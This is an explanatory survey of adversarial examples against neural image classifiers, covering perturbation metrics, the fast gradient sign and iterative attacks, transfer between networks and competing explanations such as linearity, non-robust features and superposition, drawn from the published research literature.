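# Adversarial examples and over-generalisation in neural networks: generation and detection

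## Classifiers, small perturbations and unfamiliar inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Typically the input is a photograph, the change is too faint for a person to notice, and the classifier is a neural network that labelled the original photograph correctly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name. Researchers have since argued about why such inputs exist and whether a detector can catch them. One proposed cause is over-generalisation, the tendency of a classifier to assign its known classes, often with high confidence, to regions of input space that its training data do not cover. If so, a system that rejects unfamiliar inputs should also reject many adversarial examples.

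### From pixels to a confidence

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of h by w pixels becomes a vector of h × w brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 3 × h × w values. A greyscale digit of 28 × 28 pixels is one point in a space of 784 dimensions, and a colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels is one in 3,072 dimensions. Image files often store each value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, so the smallest step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently when every pixel differs by less than this step.

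The network passes the vector through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which are the network's parameters. Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional (CNNs), so they apply the same small filters across the whole image. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label.

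A function called softmax turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to one. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats, dogs and trucks, and for one picture the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so softmax gives 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for truck. The label is "cat" and the confidence, the largest of the three numbers, is 67%. Adding 10 to every logit would leave these outputs the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 would raise the confidence to 87%.

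Researchers usually read these numbers as probabilities, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) do in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but this reading needs some care. A photograph of something outside the three classes, such as a teapot, would also produce three numbers that sum to one, so at least one of them would have to be a third or more.

### What a gradient with respect to the input is

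Training requires a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The usual choice is minus the natural logarithm of the softmax value for the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a truck. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The training program then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

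An attacker can hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gives one number for every pixel value. The number's sign shows whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers the loss, and its size shows how quickly. If the number for one pixel is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. That is a small increase, but an image has hundreds or thousands of values, and the attacker can shift each one in the direction that raises the loss. Backpropagation also computes this gradient with little computation, and most published attacks start from it.

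### The image collections

Nearly all the experiments use a handful of public datasets:

- MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels each, of which 10,000 are for testing.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, 32 × 32 pixels each, of ten kinds of object such as trucks and aeroplanes.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images as CIFAR-10, in 100 classes.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of colour photographs of the digits on buildings.
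- ImageNet, in its usual form, is a task with much larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

MNIST is far easier than the other datasets. An ordinary convolutional network classifies over 99% of its test images correctly, and a defence that looks good on MNIST may do nothing on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, therefore warn against evaluating a defence on MNIST alone.

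### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

The 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner also defines adversarial examples relative to a natural input x, one that nobody has tampered with, and the label l that the classifier gives it. A second input x′ is an untargeted adversarial example if it is close to x and the classifier gives it any label other than l. It is a targeted adversarial example if it is close to x and the classifier gives it a particular wrong label t that the attacker chose beforehand. For the cat picture, an untargeted attack succeeds with either "dog" or "truck", while an attack that targets "truck" fails if the label is "dog". Targeted attacks are harder, and an attacker who can run one against every wrong class can produce an untargeted attack by keeping the result closest to x. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls any attempt of this sort against a finished model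 an "evasion attack".

"Close" has to mean something measurable. Two distances do most of the work:

- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. A limit of 0.03 lets the attacker alter every value in the image, but none by more than 0.03.
- The L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance: square the change to each value, add up the squares and take the square root.

L2 and L-infinity distances can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.031 and an L2 distance of 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 by both measures, so this second change is smaller by L2 but about thirty times larger by L-infinity. Perturbation sizes from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same measure. Szegedy's group reports a variant of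 L2, the root-mean-square change per pixel, which for a 784-pixel MNIST image is the L2 distance divided by 28.

Neither distance matches human perception very well. Carlini and Wagner (2016) say that no distance metric perfectly measures perceptual similarity. The same size of change can also be more visible in some datasets than in others. MNIST images are close to pure black and white, and Goodfellow and colleagues observe that people can still read the digits easily after every pixel has changed by 0.25. A change of that size would be obvious in a colour photograph. This is why Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning*, let their one-step attacks change each pixel by 0.2 on MNIST but only by 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

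### What the attacker has and knows

A white-box attack uses the parameters and gradients of the model it targets. A transfer attack doesn't need them, because the attacker trains a substitute network, makes adversarial examples against it and submits them to the target. This often works because many adversarial examples made for one network are also misclassified by networks with a different number of layers or a different training set, as Szegedy and colleagues found.

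When a detector protects a classifier, attacks also differ in whether they take the detector into account. An unaware attack targets only the classifier, while an adaptive attack looks for an input that the classifier mislabels and the detector lets through. Awareness of the detector is independent of access to parameters, and the 2017 study by Carlini and Wagner used three combinations of the two. The weakest attacker had the classifier's parameters but did not know that a detector existed. The second knew what kind of detector was in place and how it was trained, but had to build a copy and hope that the results would transfer, which makes this attack both adaptive and a transfer attack. The strongest attacker had the parameters of both the classifier and the detector.

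The older labels don't separate these cases clearly. Abbasi and colleagues call their tests "black-box", meaning that the attacker trains a local classifier and is unaware of the defence, so in the terms above these are unaware transfer attacks. NIST uses "black-box" more broadly, to include attackers who send queries to the model and study its replies, and counts adaptive attacks as a kind of white-box attack. Stopping an unaware transfer attack is a fairly easy test, so a detector that fails it is very unlikely to stop an attacker who knows about the detector.

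### Over-generalisation and the two moons

The two moons toy problem illustrates over-generalisation. Its data are points on a plane in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Because each input is only two numbers, the whole plane can be coloured by the class a trained network would assign to each point. *Controlling Over-Generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues, 2018) does this for a small three-layer network. The boundary runs between the crescents and continues to the edges of the picture, with one class on each side. The network assigns every point to one of these classes, even though most of the plane contains no data. Adding a rejection class, an extra output for "none of the known classes", can shrink the regions assigned to the original classes back towards the crescents, provided that the training points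 for this class surround both crescents.

A network's decision boundary in regions without training data still depends on the data elsewhere, the architecture and the training procedure, but there are no examples in those regions to correct it. In the companion paper, Abbasi and colleagues call the network's decisions outside the training distribution "totally arbitrary", which is a little strong.

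Part of over-generalisation is simply built in. Some logit is always the largest, so a plain classifier always returns a label. High confidence is not built in, since softmax could perfectly well return 10% for each of ten classes. Measurements show that it usually doesn't. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, took a network trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and recorded its average confidence on several kinds of image. On CIFAR-10 test images it was 95%. On SVHN it was 80%, although no CIFAR-10 class has anything to do with house numbers, and on smoothed random noise it was 83%. (They also proved that for a common family of networks confidence approaches 100% as an input moves far enough away in almost any direction.)

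An out-of-distribution input comes from outside the kinds of data a network was trained to classify, as images of house numbers do for a CIFAR-10 network. Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the task. CIFAR-100 images are ordinary inputs for a CIFAR-100 network, but they can serve as out-of-distribution inputs for a CIFAR-10 network if the classes that overlap with CIFAR-10 are removed. The Abbasi group removed the vehicles and several groups of mammals for this reason.

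The house number resembles a point in an empty corner of the two-moons plane, far from both crescents. The adversarial example resembles a training point near the boundary that someone has moved just far enough to cross it. Both points get a known class and neither coincides with a training point, but only the first is far from the training data.

On MNIST, adversarial examples can lie much closer to real digits than random noise does. Those that Carlini and Wagner made for an unprotected network in 2017 lay at an average L2 distance of 2.05 from their originals. An image of uniform random noise lies about 16 from any pure black-and-white digit, since the squared difference averages one third per pixel over 784 pixels.

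Over-generalisation can explain adversarial examples only if a tiny perturbation is enough to move an image out of the region that the training data cover, so that the result is unfamiliar despite being near. Hein and colleagues accept something like this. They write that adversarial examples typically lie off the thin surface that natural images occupy and are in that sense out-of-distribution, even though their distance from it is small. If the immediate surroundings of each training image are instead treated as covered, a detector could reject every distant input and still accept the adversarial examples.

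Pixel distance cannot determine which description is right. Szegedy and colleagues noted that people expect a network to generalise in two ways. It should give images very close to a training image the same label as that image, an expectation that adversarial examples violate. It should also recognise the same object from another viewpoint, even though that image may be far away in pixel space. A distant image can therefore be familiar, so "not covered by the training data" needs a better definition than being far from the training data in pixel space.

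### Accuracy, rejection and error

When a classifier can reject inputs, its accuracy, error rate and rejection rate sum to 100%. Accuracy is the share of inputs it accepts and labels correctly, the error rate is the share it accepts and labels incorrectly, and the rejection rate is the share it rejects. For adversarial examples, a correct label or a rejection counts as a success, so the error rate matters most. Out-of-distribution inputs have no correct label, so rejection is the only good outcome.

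Abbasi and colleagues report all three rates on clean CIFAR-10 test images for two networks of the same design, one plain and one with a rejection class. The last row of the table below describes an imaginary system that rejects every input.

| System | Accuracy | Rejection rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 90.53% | none | 9.47% |
| Network with a rejection class | 86.65% | 8.74% | 4.61% |
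| Rejects every input | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last system has the lowest error rate of the three, and no attack could make it mislabel an image, but it is useless because it never labels anything. The network with a rejection class, in the middle row, also gives up correct answers to avoid mistakes, but to a lesser degree. Per hundred clean images, it makes about five fewer mistakes than the plain network and gives about four fewer correct answers.

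On clean images, the rejection rate is also the false positive rate, the share of ordinary inputs that a detector wrongly flags. Some papers, including those by Abbasi et al. and Hein et al., instead treat ordinary images as the "positive" class, so a wrongly rejected one is a false negative.

A detection rate means little without the false positive rate. In their 2017 tests, Carlini and Wagner found that two detectors could catch 70% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 only at a false positive rate of 40%, which they considered a failure in itself. Flagging inputs at random would catch 40% of the attacks at the same false positive rate. If one input in a thousand were an attack, such a detector would catch 70 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 inputs and wrongly flag nearly 40,000 ordinary images.

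## 2013–2014: The first adversarial examples and the linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues treated the making of a targeted adversarial example as a search for the smallest change that works. For an image x with m pixel values and a wrong label l, they wanted the change r that solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here f(x + r) is the label of the changed image, ‖r‖₂ is the L2 distance, and the last condition keeps the pixel values in their normal range.

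The condition on the label is awkward for an optimiser, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no gradient to follow. They therefore replaced it with the loss for label l, which falls gradually as the network's output moves towards l:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The constant c sets how heavily the optimiser penalises a large change r. If c is too high, the optimiser keeps r so small that the label stays the same, and if it is too low, the label changes but r is larger than it needs to be. The researchers tried different values of c to find the smallest change that still produced label l. For each value they used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. With a neural network this search can miss the best solution, so the distances in the paper are upper limits on how far an image lies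 from the nearest misclassified image.

The method produced a visually close adversarial example for every image tested, on every network. Six of the models were small MNIST classifiers: three linear ones, two networks with two hidden layers, and one built on an autoencoder (a network that first learns to reproduce its input). The tests also covered AlexNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet, and a car detector built on a network with about a billion parameters. On AlexNet, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged only 0.0065.

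Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. For one of the MNIST networks with hidden layers, an average adversarial change of 0.063 per pixel was enough to bring accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hard for people to read, but 51% of them still got the right label. The networks were therefore fragile mainly in particular directions that random noise almost never hits.

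The most surprising results came from testing the same examples on other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. Then they made adversarial examples for each network from the test images and tested them on the other two. They repeated the test after enlarging every change to an average of 0.1 per pixel.

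| Examples made for | Shown to | Error at the smallest size (about 0.06) | Error at size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (same data) | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A (same data) | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C (other data) | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C (other data) | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A (other data) | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B (other data) | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | each network | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

All three networks mislabelled about 2% of the untouched test images, so noise added almost no errors. The smallest adversarial changes also added few errors when the second network had been trained on different data. This is partly to be expected, because a change that only just crosses one network's decision boundary will often fall short of another's. Making the changes larger in the same direction raised the error rate to between 22% and 50%, which means that networks with no training images in common were vulnerable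 to changes in some of the same directions.

The paper also gives rough upper bounds on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could amplify a small change. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small one would rule them out. The authors acknowledge that this analysis does not explain why the examples carry over to other networks.

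They guessed that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets". These pockets would be so rare that ordinary test images never land in them, yet so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. They added that they did not really know how common these inputs were.

### Evasion attacks in computer security

Security researchers were already studying inputs altered to get past a classifier, such as spam with disguised words. Their early work covered linear classifiers and a few related types. In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (the online version dates from 2017). Their method used gradients, so it applied to any classifier whose score changes smoothly with the input, including neural networks.

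Biggio and colleagues fixed a maximum distance from the original input and searched within it for the lowest possible "malicious" score. They reasoned that a defender could catch inputs that only just cross the boundary by moving the threshold a little, so their attacker uses the full allowed distance to get a confident mistake. Szegedy's group instead looked for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

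They mainly tested the attack on a detector of malicious PDF files that counts keywords in the file's structure. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but can't safely remove them, so the attack could only raise the counts. When a linear detector's threshold was set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding five to ten keywords got a malicious file past it almost every time. An attacker who had to train a substitute detector on just 100 files did nearly as well. The same algorithm also made a linear classifier misclassify a handwritten 3 as a 7.

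Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their scores were nearly flat around many malicious files, which left the search without a gradient to follow. Biggio and colleagues improved the attack by adding a term that pulled the file towards typical harmless ones. They also remarked that training barely constrains a classifier's score where there are no data, which is close to the later idea of over-generalisation.

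These attacks did not have to be invisible, since a malicious PDF only has to keep working. Szegedy's group had raised a different question, which was why a change that people can't see is enough to make a network misclassify an image.

### The linear argument

In 2014, Goodfellow and Szegedy, who had both worked on the 2013 paper, argued with Shlens that adversarial examples arise because the networks are too linear. Before then, researchers usually suspected that deep networks are so non-linear, and fit their training data so closely, that they behave erratically between the training points.

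The 2013 experiments already contained evidence against overfitting as the cause. Linear classifiers have no hidden layers, and L-BFGS found adversarial examples for them too, with changes of 0.06 to 0.14 per pixel. One of these classifiers had such a strong penalty on large weights that it misclassified 21.2% of its training images and 20% of its test images, so it was not overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues put most emphasis on the transfer of adversarial examples between networks. If the examples came from accidents of one training run, a network trained on other images should not misclassify them too, and it certainly should not choose the same wrong label.

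Their alternative starts from a linear classifier for two classes. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. The sign of this score, w·x + b, decides the class. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the score rises most when they add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative, which is the change η = ε·sign(w). With n pixels and an average absolute weight of m, this raises the score by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the L-infinity distance stays at ε.

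An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If a linear model's weights are all +0.1 or −0.1, changing each pixel by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per pixel, or 784 × 0.01 = 7.84 in total.

If a coin toss instead decides the sign of each pixel's change, each contribution is +0.01 or −0.01, and most of them cancel. The average shift is zero, and its typical size is the standard deviation. Variances of independent terms add up, so the variance is 784 × 0.0001 = 0.0784 and the standard deviation is 0.28. The aligned change is 28 times as effective, because n terms of equal size add up to n times one term when their signs match but typically only √n times one term when their signs are random, and 784/√784 = 28. Both changes have the same L-infinity distance of 0.1 and the same L2 distance of 2.8.

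If an image's score, the difference between the two logits, is 4, softmax gives 98% confidence in one class. A typical random change that lowers the score reduces it to 3.72, and the confidence stays at about 98%. The aligned change reduces the score to −3.84, which makes the classifier 98% confident in the other class.

For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, the factor would be 55 instead of 28. But high dimension alone is not sufficient, because real differences between classes can also add up over the pixels. If the average images of two classes differed by 0.5 at every pixel, in the direction of the weights, an attacker would need to change each pixel by 0.25 to get from one average to the midpoint, however many pixels there were. The linear argument therefore also needs the premise that classifiers put much of their weight on differences that are small at each pixel.

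Recent measurements show that the size of the change an attack needs depends on the input's dimension. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared versions of the same image collections at different resolutions. In one collection, the mean squared change per pixel needed for an untargeted attack fell to about a fifteenth as the resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels. The linear argument predicts this, but the paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the networks.

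### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, although nonlinear, are close enough to linear for small adversarial perturbations to fool them. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, and a maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several linear functions, is also piecewise linear. Designers choose such units because they make training easier.

Near a given image, then, the loss should behave roughly like a linear function of the pixels, with the gradient in the role of the weights. This leads directly to an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

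x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the input gradient of the loss for the correct label. The attacker computes it once and keeps only the signs. A pixel with a gradient of 3 and a pixel with a gradient of 0.001 both move by ε, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and moving one pixel less would not let another move more. This is the most damaging change within the limit for a linear two-class model, but only an approximation for a deep network. Later attacks improved on it by taking many small steps.

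The paper reports these results:

| Classifier | Data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two classes (3 or 7) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Linear, ten classes | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The classifier of 3s and 7s had misclassified only 1.6% of the unmodified digits. Rescaling had left the CIFAR-10 image values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so ε can't be read on the 0-to-1 scale for those images. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large convolutional network, gave to a photograph from ImageNet.

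The method is fast, but its perturbations are larger than necessary. On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 amounts to an L2 distance of 7, about four times that of the L-BFGS perturbations from 2013. The method's success is evidence for the linear view, since a single gradient step would usually fail if the loss were highly nonlinear between x and x′. Goodfellow and colleagues also varied ε for a single image along the attack direction. The logits changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of ε, which would not be expected if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets.

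They tested several other explanations on MNIST, all with ε = 0.25. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still made 91.1% errors when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, although averaging should have cancelled the errors if they came from quirks of individual networks. They also tested whether a model that learns what digits look like, as well as how to tell them apart, might do better, but it made 97.5% errors. Training with random changes of ±ε to each pixel left the error rate at 86.2%, which fits the arithmetic above, because a random change has almost no component in the harmful direction.

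Adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels, did help. It lowered the maxout network's error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. This success also shows a limit of the linear explanation, which accounts for how a tiny change can have a large effect, but not for why training produces weights that allow it. A network with hidden layers can represent a function that stays constant around each training point, but ordinary training does not favour such a function.

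### Features that predict the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a rival explanation based on the data. It argues that images contain faint patterns that really do predict the label, that classifiers learn these patterns because they improve accuracy, and that adversarial examples alter them.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. For example, the shape of an ear may be robust, while a faint texture that correlates with cats may not be. Ordinary training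 rewards a network for using both kinds of feature.

Their main evidence comes from an experiment in which every training label looks wrong:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
2. Change the image slightly so that an ordinary trained network labels it "cat".
3. Store the changed image with the label "cat". To a person it is still plainly a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on untouched images with their correct labels.

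They chose the new class in two ways: at random for each image, or by a fixed rule that assigned all images of one class to the same other class. The table gives the new network's accuracy on untouched test images for CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
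| Changed images, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network must have learned to recognise real cats from the small changes, since nothing else in the images was correlated with the label "cat".

In the random version, a small change might slightly alter a robust feature, and a network could learn from that. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, which found that this effect accounts for a small amount of accuracy. The fixed rule avoids this problem because the visible content points to the wrong answer. A network that learned from the visible dogs would call every real dog a cat, and its accuracy would be close to zero.

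Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the result on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, getting 62.0% with random classes and 33.4% with a fixed rule.

It is strong evidence against the idea that adversarial changes are meaningless noise, but much weaker evidence against the linear argument. Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed that networks trained on different data learn similar weights because those weights work on new data. A change aligned with such weights would carry information about the label. The linear argument describes how small changes add up, and the account based on label information describes why the network is sensitive to them.

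The two do disagree about what causes the vulnerability, and each side has an experiment. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a version of the training set that mostly contained robust features. An ordinary network trained on it became partly resistant, so they concluded that vulnerability is a property of the dataset and not only of the training method. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, changing the data helped only against small perturbations. Such a network kept 42.2% accuracy under attack with an ε of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a normally trained one. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, while adversarial training on the original images gave 61.6%.

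Goodfellow and colleagues instead kept the data and changed the model to a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near particular points. The fast gradient sign method still caused a 55.4% error rate on MNIST, but the network's average confidence in those errors was just 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for maxout. Models trained on the same dataset can therefore differ greatly in their confidence when they are wrong. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that resisted attack could not fit even their training data well.

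### Crowded representations

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that the field still has no widely accepted explanation, and propose one based on the network's internal layers. A layer with n units can hold only n features in directions that don't overlap. If most features are absent from most images, a network can store many more than n by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps normally do little harm, but an attacker can exploit them by slightly activating many features at once. If a target feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 others, and the attacker raises each of those by 0.1, the target rises by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. The linear argument involves the same sum of many small aligned terms, but here the sum occurs inside the network.

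Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then try to reconstruct them. When the features were made rarer, the networks packed more of them together. The more crowded networks were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped at one arrangement of the features. Adversarial training reduced the crowding.

The evidence from real networks is more limited. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could only check, using an indirect measure, whether adversarially trained networks appear to have less of it. By that measure they do, but Gorton and Lewis accept that superposition may be one cause among several.

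In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a geometric explanation closer to over-generalisation. They found that the inputs a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real images of that class vary along only 10 to 20, so every image is close to inputs that the network assigns to every class.

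### What each account predicts about transfer

All these explanations have to account for transfer, but they expect it under different conditions.

| Account | A second network should make the same mistake when |
|---|---|
| Overfitting or isolated pockets | it learned from much the same data; otherwise hardly ever |
| Linear behaviour | its scores respond to the pixels in roughly the same directions |
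| Predictive features | it relies on the same fragile features |
| Superposition | it packs the same features into overlapping directions |

The 2013 tests with separate training halves are already strong evidence against the first row. Goodfellow and colleagues then tested the second. They took adversarial examples made for a maxout network and looked at the cases where another model also got them wrong. A linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network in 84.6% of those cases. An RBF network, which behaves much less like a linear function, did so in 54.3%. Choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%. The linear account predicts that the linear classifier would agree more often, but 54.3% is still high for a model that was expected to be an exception. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linearity explains a significant part of transfer.

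Ilyas and colleagues tested the third row by training five network designs on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images. This supports the shared-features account but can't exclude the linear one, because networks that use the same features also tend to have similar gradients.

A sharper test is to look for adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks. If predictive features were the whole explanation, there should be hardly any, since other networks would have learned those features too. But in 2019 Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that fool one network and leave others of the same design unaffected, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these do not exploit predictive features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical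 discussion of the relabelling experiment, therefore makes too strong a claim when it calls it an "unavoidable conclusion" that the features responsible are not just the result of overfitting or noise.

Crawford and colleagues repeated Nakkiran's construction and used the resulting examples in the relabelling experiment. The new networks scored 11.3% with random classes and 7.8% with a fixed rule, about the same as guessing, so changes that don't transfer carry almost no information about real images. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts also returned about 86% of these examples to their original label, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one.

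Crawford and colleagues measured how common these bugs are when the attacker isn't trying to make them. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network and gave each successful example to four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. If the outputs of those four barely moved, they counted the example as a bug of the original network. By this standard, 51.4% of the successful examples were bugs at an ε of 1/255, 32.3% at 3/255, 10.4% at 5/255 and 0.1% at 8/255. The count depends on the threshold for "barely". It also can't show that features cause transfer, because it defines a bug by its failure to transfer. The relabelling result is the independent evidence for that.

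These figures fit the 2013 table, in which the smallest changes rarely fooled a network trained on other data but larger ones often did. They also help explain why a transfer attack is an easy test for a defence, because it mostly uses examples that fool many networks and hardly any that fool only one.

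## 2015–2017: Stronger ways to generate adversarial examples

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers improved on the one-step fast gradient sign method with attacks that compute the gradient repeatedly. Some search for the most damaging change to the input within a fixed size limit, and others for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

Attacks are also the main way to measure a network's robustness. Like the 2013 search, they can miss adversarial examples closer to the original input, so a weak attack makes a network look safer than it is.

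### Choosing the wrong label

The one-step method raises the loss for the correct label and leaves the new label to chance. On ImageNet this often gives dull mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, remark. They preferred to pick a target class t and lower the loss for that class. With a single step, the targeted version is:

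x′ = x − ε·sign(∇Lₜ)

Lₜ is the loss for label t, and the minus sign makes it fall. They targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability on the original image, since that class usually has little to do with the correct one. For example, the network might label a dog as an aeroplane. For the cat picture with logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck, the target would be "truck". The attack takes the same computation as before, one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the attacker doesn't need to know the correct label.

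However, one step often fails to reach a class that the attacker has chosen. Carlini and Wagner tried it on 1,000 images from each of three datasets, with a random target class and the best ε for each image. It succeeded for 51% of CIFAR-10 images, 42% of MNIST images and only 2% of ImageNet images. Making ε larger did not help with the rest.

### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues got much better results by repeating the step with a small step size α:

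x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇L(xₖ)))

The clip function keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range of 0 to 255. If a pixel started at brightness 100 and ε is 16, it may end anywhere from 84 to 116, so clip changes 117 to 116. For a targeted attack, the attacker subtracts the sign of ∇Lₜ instead. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one brightness level at a time and took ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was fewer. For ε = 16, that is 20 steps, which take 20 times the computation of the one-step method.

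Small steps work better because a gradient describes the loss only near the current image. Suppose that brightening one pixel by d changes the loss by d − 10d². The slope is 1 − 20d, which is positive at the start, so the sign method brightens the pixel. A single step of ε = 0.1 takes d to 0.1, where the loss is back at its original value. With steps of 0.01, the method stops at d = 0.05, where the slope is zero and the loss is 0.025 higher than at the start. In a real network, changing the other pixels also alters this slope, so recomputing the gradient helps even when no pixel has overshot.

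If the loss were exactly linear, the signs would never change and both attacks would end at the same image. The advantage of iteration therefore roughly measures what the linear explanation leaves out, and on ImageNet that advantage is large. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a convolutional network, with all 50,000 validation images. The one-step method cut accuracy by about half at the smallest ε, then hardly improved until ε passed 32 levels, beyond which it mostly destroyed the content of the images for people as well. The iterated attacks fooled the network more often with much finer changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), a follow-up by the same three researchers, reported error rates of 63% to 69% for the one-step method and over 99% for iterating towards the least likely class.

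Finer changes are also more fragile. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the printouts with a phone and found that the network still misclassified a large fraction of the photographs. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the one-step examples held up well in this test, but the iterated ones did not.

The iterated method is a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), the name that most later papers use. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as:

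xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α·sign(∇L(xₖ)))

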